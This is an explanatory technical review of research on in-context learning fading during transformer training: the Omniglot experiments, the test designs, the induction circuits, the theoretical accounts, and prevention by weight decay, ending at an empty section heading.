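# Whether in-context learning that fades during transformer training can be restored

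## In-context learning, in-weights learning, and three meanings of "restore"

In-context learning (ICL) is a trained neural network's ability to work out a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations can then translate another English word. In-weights learning (IWL) is slower. Training adjusts the weights over many steps until they hold the associations, and the network answers from those. Small transformers that could solve a task either way often begin with in-context learning and later lose it, while the training loss (the error that training reduces) keeps falling. Researchers call this fading, or transience.

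Experiments on whether in-context learning can return after it fades measure different things. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of the task, the tests, and the circuit in the network that performs in-context learning.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each item in its input sequence into a vector, called an embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each position in the sequence has its own part of this channel, which starts as the item's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. Attention layers contain several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier positions it draws on, and others determine what information it moves.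 MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. The last step, the unembedding, converts the final vector into a score for every possible output.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that earlier research located memorized associations mainly in the MLP layers. But a transformer with only attention layers can store them too.

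Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They can use a checkpoint to test the network as it was at that moment, resume training from there, or transplant a layer into a checkpoint from another stage of training. A faded checkpoint is one saved after in-context learning has disappeared.

### A task with two solutions

Most of the work on fading uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built it to study how people and machines learn a new concept from a single example (*The Omniglot challenge*, 2019). It has 1,623 characters, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class, and each drawing is an exemplar of its class.

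Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, turned the collection into a sequence task. The network receives eight exemplars, each followed by its label (an arbitrary whole number), and then a ninth exemplar, the query, whose label it learns to predict. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight pairs come from the query's class. Three more come from one other class, so that the network cannot succeed by repeating the most common label.

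The labels stay the same throughout training, so a network can solve the task in two ways. It can compare the query with the exemplars and copy the label of those that match. It can also ignore the exemplars and recall the character's label, which it has learned over millions of sequences. This second method requires sorting 32,000 images (1,600 classes of 20 drawings each) under 1,600 labels. Memorizing whole sequences isn't feasible, since about 1.87 × 10²⁷ are possible by Singh and colleagues' estimate, and their networks see at most 6.4 × 10⁸.

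On a bursty training sequence, both solutions give the same answer, so researchers cannot tell from training accuracy which one a network is using. They need to test the network on sequences that never occur in training.

### Three tests, worked through on one example

The 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues illustrates the tests with a small example in which letters stand for characters. Throughout training, X has the label 23, Y has 24, A has 0 and B has 1.

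| Sequence | Context | Query | Answer from the context | Answer from the weights | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23 (three times), Y 24 (three times), A 0 and B 1 (once each), in mixed order | X | 23 | 23 | not a test |
| ICL test | X 0 (four times), Y 1 (four times), in mixed order | X | 0 | no basis for choosing 0 or 1 | 1/2 |
| IWL test | A 0, C 2, F 5, B 1, Y 24 … | X | no match to copy | 23 | 1/1,600 |
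| Flip test | X 24 (four times), Y 23 (four times), in mixed order | X | 24 | 23 | 1/2 if only 23 and 24 count |

In the ICL test, X and Y have the labels 0 and 1, which are reassigned for each sequence, and only those two outputs count toward the score. The link the network learned between X and 23 doesn't help here, so scoring well above 50% requires using the pairs in the context. Chan and colleagues ran this test mainly on characters the network had never seen. Scores on familiar characters were only slightly higher, which is good evidence that the networks were not relying on memory.

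The IWL test removes X and its label from the context. The network then needs an association stored in its weights to produce 23, since guessing among all 1,600 labels almost never succeeds. A network that only copies from the context will produce one of the wrong labels. But a low score does not imply that the network uses in-context learning. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a hybrid, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which uses stored associations but works only if the right label appears somewhere in the context.

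The flip test swaps the labels so that the context and the weights give different answers. An answer of 24 comes from the context and an answer of 23 from the weights. By convention 24 counts as correct, so a score of 1 means the model always answers from the context, and a score of 0 means it always answers from the associations stored in its weights. A score near one half is ambiguous because it could reflect either an even balance between the two strategies or plain guessing.

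The flip test is also the more demanding measure of in-context learning, because the network has to override a label it has learned, whereas the ICL test removes that label as an option. For a long stretch of training, the two-layer networks of 2025 scored above chance on the ICL test while already relying mostly on stored associations in the flip test. A claim that in-context learning has come back therefore means little without knowing which test the network passed and by how much.

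### The circuit that copies from context

The best understood mechanism for in-context learning is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in two different layers. Elhage and colleagues found it in small language models. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, took it apart on an Omniglot task with two labelled exemplars and a query. For the sequence X 23 Y 24 X, it works like this:

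1. At the position of the label 23, a head in the first layer directs its attention to the position just before, which holds X.
2. The same head copies information about X into the residual stream at the label's position. That position now holds the label 23 together with a record that X preceded it. A head that does this is a previous-token head.
3. In the second layer, the induction head draws on three pieces of information: the current item (X, at the end of the sequence), the records of what preceded each earlier position, and the labels themselves.
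4. It compares the current item with those records. The match falls on the position of 23, because X came just before it.
5. It copies 23 to the output.

The mechanism depends on the shift by one position. A head that simply searched for an earlier X would find the drawing of X instead of the label after it. The shift is also why the circuit takes two layers in a standard transformer. An earlier head must write the records before the second head can match against them.

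These steps work the same way whatever X is and whichever number follows it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) make this point about language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, where the circuit continues even random sequences that repeat. On Omniglot, an induction circuit can therefore handle new characters, new labels and swapped labels, provided it recognizes two drawings of one character as similar enough to match. It is less certain how much of in-context learning the circuit accounts for in large models. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small attention-only models, where removing induction heads removed most of the ability, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

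The circuit is also slow to form. In the 2024 experiments, the labels changed with every sequence, so the networks could solve the task only through in-context learning. They first got stuck at about 50% accuracy, guessing between the two labels in the context, and then improved abruptly to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues traced the delay to three parts of the computation that have to develop together: the first layer's attention to the previous item, the matching, and the copying of the label to the output. When they supplied two of the three ready-made from the start of training, the remaining one developed smoothly and much sooner. A network that has kept some of these parts could therefore rebuild the circuit faster than one that has kept none.

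### What the 2022 experiments established

Chan and colleagues asked why large language models learn in context when nobody explicitly trains them to. Their answer lay largely in the statistics of the training data. They varied one property at a time and found that in-context learning grew stronger with a higher share of bursty sequences, more classes (from 100 to 1,600, then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings), and several possible labels for each character. Variation within a class also helped, evidently because it hampered memorizing more than matching. This surprised them, since 20 different drawings of a character make a harder problem than one drawing repeated.

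Most of these changes weakened in-weights learning at the same time. In-context and in-weights learning coexisted only when some characters were much more frequent than others. The frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the character of rank x appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 1, roughly the skew of natural language, the networks memorized the ten most common characters and still read the answer from context for new characters. Recurrent networks of matching size never learned in context on the same data.

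The paper also briefly mentions that some networks lost an early tendency toward in-context learning as training went on. Its runs ended after about 500,000 steps. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps and saw in-context learning fade even when every training sequence was bursty.

### Prevention, revival and a surviving component

"Restoring" in-context learning can refer to three results, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

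Prevention keeps the ability from disappearing. The intervention begins before the fade, often at the first training step, and the network never loses anything. A common method is L2 regularization, also known as weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the quantity that training minimizes:

L = L_task + λ Σ w²

Here L_task measures prediction error, the sum runs over the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on their size. Between two solutions that predict equally well, the penalty favours the one with smaller weights. If matching and copying needs smaller weights than memorizing thousands of drawings, the right λ can shift training toward in-context learning. But success with a penalty applied from the start of training does not show that the same penalty would restore in-context learning after memorizing has replaced it.

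Revival is the return of in-context learning in a network that had it and lost it. To show revival, an experimenter has to start from a faded checkpoint and change its weights so that the scores rise again. Some transformers, for instance, learn linear regression from examples in their input and later overfit to the regression problems in their training set. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) applied a projection to the trained weights of such transformers, which closed roughly half the gap to the best performance that early stopping would have given.

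A surviving component is a piece of the old circuit that still works after the behaviour has gone. In the two-layer networks studied in 2025, the induction heads in the second layer changed little during the fade, while the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous item. Singh and colleagues also put the second layer from late in training into a new network, which then learned to answer from context quickly. This shows that the layer can be reused, but it is not a revival, because the new network had never had in-context learning to lose.

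### Why retraining needs a fresh network for comparison

Suppose someone trains a faded checkpoint further on ICL-only data, meaning sequences that reassign the labels every time, and its ICL test score returns to its earlier level. Remnants of the old circuit may have made this possible. But a network with random weights might also learn the task from such data, so the faded network may have relearned it without using any remnants, and the final score would be the same in both cases.

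The speed of learning is more informative. A fresh network with the same architecture trains on the same data, and the experimenter compares how many steps each network needs to reach the same accuracy:

R = T_faded / T_fresh

If R is close to 1, the network's earlier training gave it no advantage. If R is far below 1, something useful remained in the weights, and if it is above 1, the earlier training put the network at a disadvantage.

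Research on machine unlearning, which tries to delete the influence of chosen training data from a network, relies on the same reasoning. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) reports how long a network takes to relearn the data after deletion. Several simpler deletion methods failed by this measure because the networks regained perfect performance on the supposedly forgotten data faster than a network that had never seen it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a related score, the Anamnesis Index, which approaches 1 when the deletion worked and falls well below 1 when information is left.

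A low R still does not identify what survived. A network trained for millions of steps on Omniglot has learned to tell characters apart, which would speed up in-context learning even if no trace of the induction circuit were left. To separate these two possible causes, one would also want to compare the network with one that had trained just as long on the same drawings without ever learning in context.

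The age of the checkpoint probably matters too. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training on data with some of the grammar's rules removed. The networks soon stopped producing the removed rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed nearly intact and began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training. The parallel is loose because the training data changed in that experiment, whereas in-context learning fades without such a change. Still, the result is a reason to expect a checkpoint from just after the fade to relearn faster than one from much later in the same run.

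## The 12-layer image-classification experiments in which in-context learning faded

Singh and colleagues kept the 2022 setting that had favoured in-context learning most and trained up to 100 times longer.

### Training for 50 million steps

Singh and colleagues' standard network had 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and 64-dimensional embeddings. A small image encoder, trained along with the rest of the network, turned each drawing into an embedding. The training data were the bursty Omniglot sequences described earlier, with 1,600 classes and 32 sequences per training step. They ran every configuration twice, from different random starting weights, and stopped some runs early once in-context learning had clearly declined.

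The score on the ICL test rose, peaked some time after the point where the 2022 runs had ended, and then fell slowly until the ability was gone. The score on the IWL test rose slowly. Meanwhile, accuracy on the training sequences was 100% and the training loss kept falling, so anyone watching only the loss would have thought the network was still improving.

The 2022 experiments had already shown some fading, but only on data where some sequences were not bursty. A network can answer those sequences only from memory, so fading there is unsurprising. In the 2023 runs, the network could answer every sequence by copying, and memorizing 32,000 drawings seems to offer no benefit to a network that copies correctly.

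Training minimizes the loss, which accuracy tracks only roughly. The loss on one sequence is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. A correct answer has a loss of about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 when p = 0.9999. Training can therefore keep changing the network after every answer is right, and most explanations of the fade concern which strategy can reduce the small remaining loss.

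These experiments used only two seeds, but other researchers have seen the same pattern. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained on the same Omniglot task with four seeds and only bursty sequences. They found that in-context learning rose early, then gradually declined as in-weights learning improved. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, reproduced the fade with a single attention layer followed by an MLP. Their inputs were points on a sphere, labelled in each sequence according to one of a fixed set of schemes. With two schemes, the network memorized them immediately. With 4, 8 or 16, in-context learning appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it faded much less.

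### Depth, classes, drawings and skew

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data to see what moved the peak and the decline.

| What they varied | Peak of in-context learning | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | no clear trend; lower with 18 layers than with 12 | about equally steep |
| Drawings per class (10, 15, 20) | higher with more drawings | steeper with more drawings |
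| Number of classes (1,600 or 12,800) | higher with more classes | more gradual with more classes |
| 256,000 drawings, arranged as 12,800 × 20 or 1,600 × 160 | higher with more classes | more gradual with more classes |
| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | much later | gradual |
| Zipf exponent 2 | in-context learning never appeared | none to measure |

The comparison at 256,000 drawings is the most informative because the amount to memorize is the same in both arrangements. Singh and colleagues suggest that more classes help because each class turns up less often. With 12,800 classes, each character is the query one-eighth as often as with 1,600, so the network is trained less often to recall its label. Variation within a class helps only up to a point, because 160 drawings per class gave a lower peak and a steeper decline than 20.

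Later results on depth conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, found stronger in-context learning and weaker in-weights learning with 12 layers than with four. In the experiments of Kapl and colleagues, the four-layer network kept more of its in-context learning. Chen and colleagues looked at checkpoints from the first 100,000 steps, long before the fade in the 2023 runs, so they may have measured how readily the ability forms rather than how long it lasts. Either way, there is little reason to expect that adding layers alone would prevent the fade.

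To test whether the effect was specific to images, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word fragments, from the four sizes of Meta's language model LLaMA. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 clusters and treated each cluster as a class with five exemplars. One cluster held the tokens for Britain, England, Madrid, Spanish and Espagne. They clustered each model's embeddings in two ways, which gave eight datasets. In-context learning was harder to obtain on these datasets, and from some starting weights it never appeared. Whenever it did appear, it later faded. Its peak was lower than on Omniglot, and it faded in fewer steps. This extends the finding to another kind of input, but the networks were still small transformers learning arbitrary labels, so the result isn't evidence that in-context learning fades in a language model.

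### Delaying the fade and stopping it

In-context learning still declined with more classes, a moderate skew, or wider embeddings within the range that Singh and colleagues tried, but it did so later or more slowly. L2 regularization was the only change that stopped the decline, at least for as long as the runs lasted. They also mention ending training at the right moment, which was the only effective way they saw at the time to keep both abilities in one network.

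The 2022 experiments show that a slow fade can look like no fade in a short run. This matters particularly for language models, because natural language has both a very large number of "classes" and a moderate skew. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be why nobody had yet documented the fade in those models.

### Two stricter tests

An appendix to the 2023 paper reports experiments with the flip test, which swaps the two context labels, and a variant of the IWL test. In these shorter runs, the networks received drawings already processed by a frozen image encoder, which makes in-context learning fade faster.

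With 12,800 classes, the score on the ordinary ICL test did not decline before the runs ended, but the flip score rose above one half and then fell, so the fade had already begun. With 1,600 classes, the flip score rose briefly but never reached one half, so even at their best these networks did not usually follow the context when it contradicted a label they had learned. The flip test reacts sooner because it is the only one of the two tests in which the label in the context conflicts with a learned one. Early in the fade, then, a network may still be able to copy labels from the context but output the learned label when the two conflict.

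The variant is called the copy-available test. As in the IWL test, the context contains no drawing of the query's character. But one of the labels on display is the right answer, attached to the wrong character:

A 0, C 2, F 5, B 23, Y 24, D 3, H 7, then the query X

Nothing here indicates that X goes with 23. A network that relied purely on stored associations would do equally well whether or not 23 was in the context, and one that purely matched and copied would find no match. The scores were higher than on the plain IWL test and began to rise earlier. The networks evidently recalled the label better when it was in the context, an early hint of context-constrained in-weights learning, the hybrid strategy that the 2025 work identified. The training data allow this dependence because a bursty context always contains the right label. This dependence also helps explain why the plain IWL score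 rose so slowly.

### Imperfect matching

Singh and colleagues offer a conjecture about why stored associations win in the end. An attention head distributes its attention with the softmax function, which gives position j the weight

e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k)

where s_j measures how well position j matches. Every weight is above zero, so a little attention always leaks to the wrong labels. The answer copied from the context then carries a trace of them, and the loss penalizes that trace however small it gets. A stored association doesn't depend on finding a match in the context, so it avoids the problem.

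The paper leaves testing this to later work. It also explains only why the network would switch strategies. What happens to the old circuit depends on a further hypothesis, that the two strategies compete for room in the residual stream, which the paper supports with experiments on wider networks. If storing associations takes up space that the induction circuit was using, this will damage the circuit, but if there is room for both, the circuit could remain in place unused.

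### A gate between two predictors

Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, put a similar idea into mathematical form. (Their group is not the one behind the 2022 experiments, whose first author is Stephanie Chan.) Their model combines two predictors:

f(x̃) = α(x̃) g(x) + (1 − α(x̃)) h(x̃)

Here x is the query and x̃ is the whole sequence. The in-weights predictor g depends only on the query and stores a separate entry for each query. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to labels whose items resemble the query. The gate α lies between 0 and 1 and can vary between sequences.

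The two predictors improve in different ways. After g has seen a query N_x times, its loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by roughly

((C − 1)/2) · ln(N_x)/N_x

where C is the number of classes. This shrinks towards zero with practice. The loss of h has a floor. If k of the L labels in the context are wrong, then, leaving out a small constant that keeps the loss finite,

loss of h ≥ k / (k + (L − k) e^(2√B))

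where B limits how sharply h can tell similar items from dissimilar ones. In the contexts of the 2023 experiments, L is 8 and k is 5. The floor is then about 0.18 for B = 1 and below 0.0001 for B = 25. It reaches zero only if no label in the context is wrong. When the true labels contain no noise, g will eventually beat any such floor. So the bound makes the soft-matching conjecture precise, though the gap may be tiny if attention can become sharp enough.

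A network in training cannot consult its future errors to decide which predictor to use. Chan and colleagues get around this by noting that each new sequence serves as a small test, since the network predicts before it updates. Their training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Predict with the current mixture of g and h.
2. Compute the loss that each would have had alone.
3. Update g on its own loss and h on its own loss.
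4. Shift the gate towards the one that did better on this input.

Regret is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Measured against the best in-weights predictor, the regret of the whole procedure is provably at most the regret of learning the gate plus that of learning g. A more general version of the bound adds a term for h. With ordinary gradient methods, the regret of learning g and the gate grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the average loss approaches that of the best in-weights predictor. The gate eventually selects whichever predictor has accumulated less loss on a given input.

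Step 3 matters most for whether in-context learning can be restored. In this procedure, h keeps training even when the gate is closed to it, so it would survive the fade in full, and reopening the gate would restore the ability at once. But this depends on a design choice. Under the usual end-to-end training, the update to h would be multiplied by (1 − α), which approaches zero as the gate closes. Nothing would then maintain h, and a weight penalty or other learning could degrade it. The theory gives a good reason for the switch but does not show that the unused predictor lasts.

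### How well the gate predicts real networks

Bryan Chan and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers, using data that mixed common and rare classes and had a relevant context 90% of the time. For comparison, they trained one network only on relevant contexts and another, the memorizing network, only on irrelevant ones. In-context learning faded as the number of training examples grew, sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and roughly when the memorizing network's error fell to the level of the other comparison network's. When the inputs were noisy enough to keep the memorizing network's error higher, in-context learning did not fade. Results on Omniglot mostly followed the same pattern, but under heavy image noise, in-context learning faded even though the memorizing network never achieved the lower error, which the researchers call surprising.

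The theory does not settle what happens in the setting of the 2023 experiments, where both strategies can answer every query. Chan and colleagues tried two versions of this setting. On Omniglot, with two pairs in the context, in-context learning weakened after a few million steps but did not disappear. On synthetic data with a single pair, always from the query's class, it did not fade. This fits the soft-matching idea, because the bound above has no floor when the context contains no wrong labels. However, Chan and colleagues caution that they could not measure which strategy was better in these cases.

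The researchers also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. Four questions used real names for the person and city, and four used invented ones. The model learned six of the eight answers. The researchers then put a contradicting statement before each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg," a made-up city. The original model answered with the city in the statement all eight times. The fine-tuned model gave that city four times, the memorized city twice, and a garbled name that matched neither twice.

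This is weaker evidence that in-context learning is transient in a real language model than Chan and colleagues take it to be. The fine-tuning questions came without any context, so the model had to answer them from memory, whereas the Omniglot networks lost in-context learning on data that copying could solve. When the statement named Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model nearly always followed it. The model could still read from context, but the new associations overrode that ability in some cases.

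### A race between two learning speeds

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain both the rise and the fade of in-context learning by how fast the network learns each strategy. Their task has K items, each labelled +1 or −1. The context holds N = 100 labelled items, including the query. They reduce a one-layer transformer to a sum of two scores, one from an MLP that receives only the query and one from an attention head that uses the context. Two parameters describe the head: β, which sets how sharply it picks out the item matching the query, and w, which sets how strongly the label it finds counts towards the answer.

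β and w start close to zero and grow at a rate proportional to c₁/N, where c₁ is the MLP's average probability of error. The attention head therefore learns slowly at first, and even more slowly as the MLP memorizes. If the MLP finishes memorizing first, in-context learning never appears. Memorization time grows roughly as K^0.7, so in-context learning is more likely to appear when there are more items. In the paper's transformer, the switch from memorization to in-context learning came at about 10,000 items. This is consistent with the benefit of more classes on Omniglot, and the explanation doesn't require the network to run out of memory.

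Once in-context learning is in place, the loss becomes approximately

L ≈ c₃ e^(−w) + (λ/2) w²

The quantity c₃ starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorizes, and λ is the strength of an L2 penalty on w. The factor e^(−w) also slows memorization, because a head that already gives the right answer leaves the MLP little error to learn from. But memorization does continue. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

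w e^w = c₃/λ

With λ = 0.001, w settles near 5.2 when c₃ is 1, then falls to about 0.57 when c₃ reaches 0.001 and about 0.01 when c₃ reaches 0.00001. As memory supplies more of the answer, a large w reduces the loss by less but carries the same penalty, so w shrinks and in-context learning fades.

Nguyen and Reddy tested a formula, derived by treating the two parts as independent, that links the loss on in-context sequences to the loss on memory sequences during the fade. Their transformer followed it closely. However, their account does not easily explain the original finding. Without a weight penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning lasts, and they obtained the fade only by penalizing the attention head more than the MLP. In-context learning faded in the standard networks of Singh and colleagues, which had no weight penalty. Nguyen and Reddy point out that penalties are hard to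 trace through larger networks, but this can't explain a fade that happens without one. More likely, the two parts are not independent in a 12-layer network.

The model is also evidence that soft attention is not a complete explanation. Its attention head uses softmax too, but without a penalty, w grows and makes up for the leak. However, the model's items are nearly perpendicular vectors and the match is an exact copy, so matching them is easier than matching two drawings of one character by different people.

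In this model, what would survive the fade depends on which parameters the penalty acts on. If it acts on w alone, β does not decay, so the head would still find the matching item and lose only the strength of its output. Training on data with reassigned labels should then restore w quickly, at first on the order of N times faster than in a fresh network, because the head already attends to the matching item. If the penalty also acts on β, as it did in Nguyen and Reddy's simulations, both decay and the head has to go through the same slow initial stretch as a new one. These predictions follow from the equations, and Nguyen and Reddy did not try to revive a faded network.

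### Signs of what remains after the fade

Bryan Chan and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether the in-context predictor stays intact. They compared a network trained on about 1,000 examples, which answered from context, with one trained on about a million, which answered from memory. The first attention layer concentrated on the context label in the network that used context and on the query in the one that used memory. The networks therefore differed in their attention, not only in a gate at the output. But because they were separate networks, the comparison does not establish whether a single circuit changes over time.

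Dragutinović and colleagues tracked a single training run. At the peak of in-context learning, the weights of the attention layer resembled a solution they had worked out by hand, which compares the query with each example and adds up the labels in proportion to similarity. By the end of training the resemblance was gone, so this small network clearly had not kept the in-context predictor unchanged and merely stopped using it. The MLP after the attention layer makes the final weights hard to interpret, so some useful part of the predictor may have remained in another form.

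Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict between in-weights and in-context learning to the embeddings. In their networks, in-weights learning was good when the final vectors for queries grouped well by character, and in-context learning was good when those vectors shifted clearly with the labels in the context, but the vectors seldom did both. When the context and the query had separate pathways, the two abilities coexisted. This suggests that memorizing may disturb the representations an induction circuit uses as input, even if the circuit's own weights change little.

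In-context learning also fades in some models that have no induction circuit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, and attributes it to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) derives fading for linear regression in a model that has no circuits at all, where the in-context solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorizing one. Such a model has no inactive in-context predictor to reactivate, and restoring in-context learning would mean removing what the later training added.

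## Preventing the fade with regularization, wider layers and repeated layers

Preventing a network from replacing its in-context learning should be easier than restoring it afterwards, and the best results on Omniglot have come from prevention. Researchers have slowed the fade by penalizing large weights, widening the embeddings and reusing layers, but only the penalty has kept the in-context score level to the end of a long run.

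### A penalty on large weights

Singh and colleagues applied L2 regularization to both the transformer and the image encoder, excluding only the parameters of batch normalization, a rescaling step. They tried several values of λ, the strength of the penalty, and kept the penalty on throughout training.

With no penalty, in-context learning rose and faded as before. Increasing λ made the decline more gradual, and when λ was large enough, the score on the ICL test stayed level for the rest of the run. At that strength, the score on the IWL test rose a little and fell again, as in-context learning had done without a penalty.

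Above λ = 0.0001, the benefit disappeared and in-context learning faded again. The IWL score stayed at zero, so in-weights learning had not replaced it, except possibly as context-constrained in-weights learning, which the IWL test would miss. Singh and colleagues call these networks over-regularized. A penalty this strong probably shrinks the weights too much for any strategy to work.

The useful range of λ therefore has an upper limit, and a different network would need its own search for that limit. Singh and colleagues hope that regularization could spare developers from monitoring in-context learning to decide when to stop training, but choosing λ requires the same monitoring.

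These results are evidence that the penalty can prevent the fade, since it was in place before in-context learning formed. No published experiment adds the penalty to a checkpoint where in-context learning has already faded. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) reports that regularization does not preserve in-context learning on tokens a model has never seen.

The regularization that preserved in-context learning left the networks with little or no in-weights learning. Part of this loss may come from the training data. Every bursty sequence contains the answer, so a network can lose the information stored in its weights without making more errors in training. Predicting ordinary text often requires facts that the context does not supply. Developers routinely train language models with weight decay, and those models still store many facts.

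Singh and colleagues also mention that weight decay improved DeepMind's Chinchilla language models only late in training, and wonder whether in-context learning would otherwise have faded at that point. This is a guess, since weight decay could help late in training for many other reasons.

### Which strategy needs smaller weights

Singh and colleagues infer from these runs that the in-context circuit has a smaller norm than the in-weights circuit, meaning that its squared weights have a smaller sum. They did not measure the two circuits separately.

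The reasoning becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose that answering from memory would lower the prediction loss by ΔL but add ΔW to the sum of squared weights. The switch then lowers the total loss only if

ΔL > λ ΔW

Memory can reduce the loss by no more than the amount that remains. If that is 0.01, memory would have to add less than 100 to the sum of squared weights to reduce the total of loss and penalty with λ = 0.0001, and less than 1,000 with λ = 0.00001. With no penalty, any reduction in loss is enough. This would explain why the decline flattened gradually as λ rose.

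At the higher penalty settings, the IWL score rose and then fell, which suggests that the penalty did more than slow memorization down. If it had only slowed memorization, the score should have risen more slowly. Those networks had begun to store associations and later lost some of them, which is easier to explain if the weights needed to store the associations added more to the penalty than they took off the prediction loss.

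Singh and colleagues got the idea of trying a penalty from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns a rule that also works on new data. If in-context learning is the more general of the two solutions on Omniglot, the fade is grokking in reverse. Earlier work had suggested that regularization helps drive grokking, so they reasoned that it might also counteract the fade.

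Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a theory of why a penalty would have this effect. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. Larger scores make correct answers more confident, which lowers the prediction loss, while the penalty pushes the weights down. A more efficient circuit gains more from each unit of weight, so training gradually moves weight towards it. Grokking then has three requirements:

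1. One circuit generalizes and another only memorizes, and both do well on the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

The third condition is reversed on Omniglot, because in-context learning develops first. Varma and colleagues simulated a case in which both circuits learn equally fast and the generalizing one is more efficient. The generalizing circuit was at least as strong as the other throughout training, and there was no late transition. A regularized Omniglot network, where the efficient circuit even has a head start, should behave similarly.

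In this theory, efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each example it adds, while a general rule covers new examples with no extra weight. Memorizing therefore takes less weight than the general rule when the dataset is below some critical size. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by training already-grokked networks further on much smaller datasets, which made the networks go back to memorizing. By the same logic, a penalty should protect in-context learning best when there are many characters to memorize, and could fail when there are few.

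The comparison with grokking has limits, though. In Varma and colleagues' theory, the strength of the penalty does not affect which circuit is more efficient, so even a weak penalty should eventually favour the same circuit as a strong one. But on Omniglot, weak penalties only slowed the decline. The runs may have been too short for a weak penalty to have its full effect. Alternatively, the two strategies may reach different prediction losses, as the conjecture about imperfect matching implies, and the penalty may have to be strong enough to outweigh the difference.

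*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the fade as a move to a more complex solution with a lower loss, and grokking as a move to a simpler solution with an equal loss. The trade-off between loss and complexity that explains the fade does not, in its basic form, explain grokking. Complexity changes in opposite directions in the two transitions, but this alone doesn't establish that one mechanism produces both.

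### Whether the penalty has to be there from the start

Singh and colleagues' runs do not show when in training the penalty matters. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) tested this on a different task. Small transformers learned to apply two fixed rearrangements of 16 symbols one after the other, and were tested on pairs of rearrangements that had never occurred together in training. A network that had only memorized the training pairs would fail.

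Training lasted 20,000 steps. Accuracy on new pairs was 0.91 with a penalty throughout training and 0.15 without one. Ali then applied a penalty four times as strong for only a quarter of training, which kept the total the same. It had no effect when applied in the first quarter (0.15), but worked as well as the full-length penalty when applied in the second (0.93). For the last quarter, the paper gives conflicting accuracies of 0.735 in its results and 0.15 in its introduction.

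This suggests that a penalty introduced after training has started can still determine which solution a network ends up with. How late it can be introduced is still unknown, which matters most for a network that has already switched strategies. The timing effect didn't carry over to modular arithmetic, a standard grokking task, where a constant penalty worked faster than one applied for a limited time.

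### Penalizing one part of the network

Singh and colleagues also penalized one part of the network at a time, because penalizing every weight does not show where the penalty has its effect. In-context learning still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, but it faded less when they penalized only the MLP layers or only the image encoder.

The first two results fit the earlier research that located memorized associations mainly in MLP layers. Penalizing those layers discourages memorization without penalizing the attention heads that match and copy, while penalizing only attention discourages in-context learning instead. Consistent with this, Nguyen and Reddy made in-context learning fade by penalizing attention more than the MLP.

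The image encoder needs a separate explanation because it is not one of the transformer's MLP layers. It may do part of the memorizing itself. To match drawings within a sequence, the network only has to detect that the query resembles some of the eight exemplars, but to recall a label, it has to distinguish the character from 1,599 others. An encoder trained together with the transformer can learn to help make that distinction.

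These experiments are better evidence of where memorizing depends on large weights than of which circuit has the smaller norm overall, because a penalty on MLP layers could weaken memory even if the in-context circuit had the larger norm. Where the associations are stored also varies with the design of the network. In-context learning also faded in the two-layer networks that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025. Those networks had no MLP layers and received drawings from a frozen encoder, so neither of the two selective penalties that helped in 2023 would have had anything to act on.

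### Wider embeddings and competition for room

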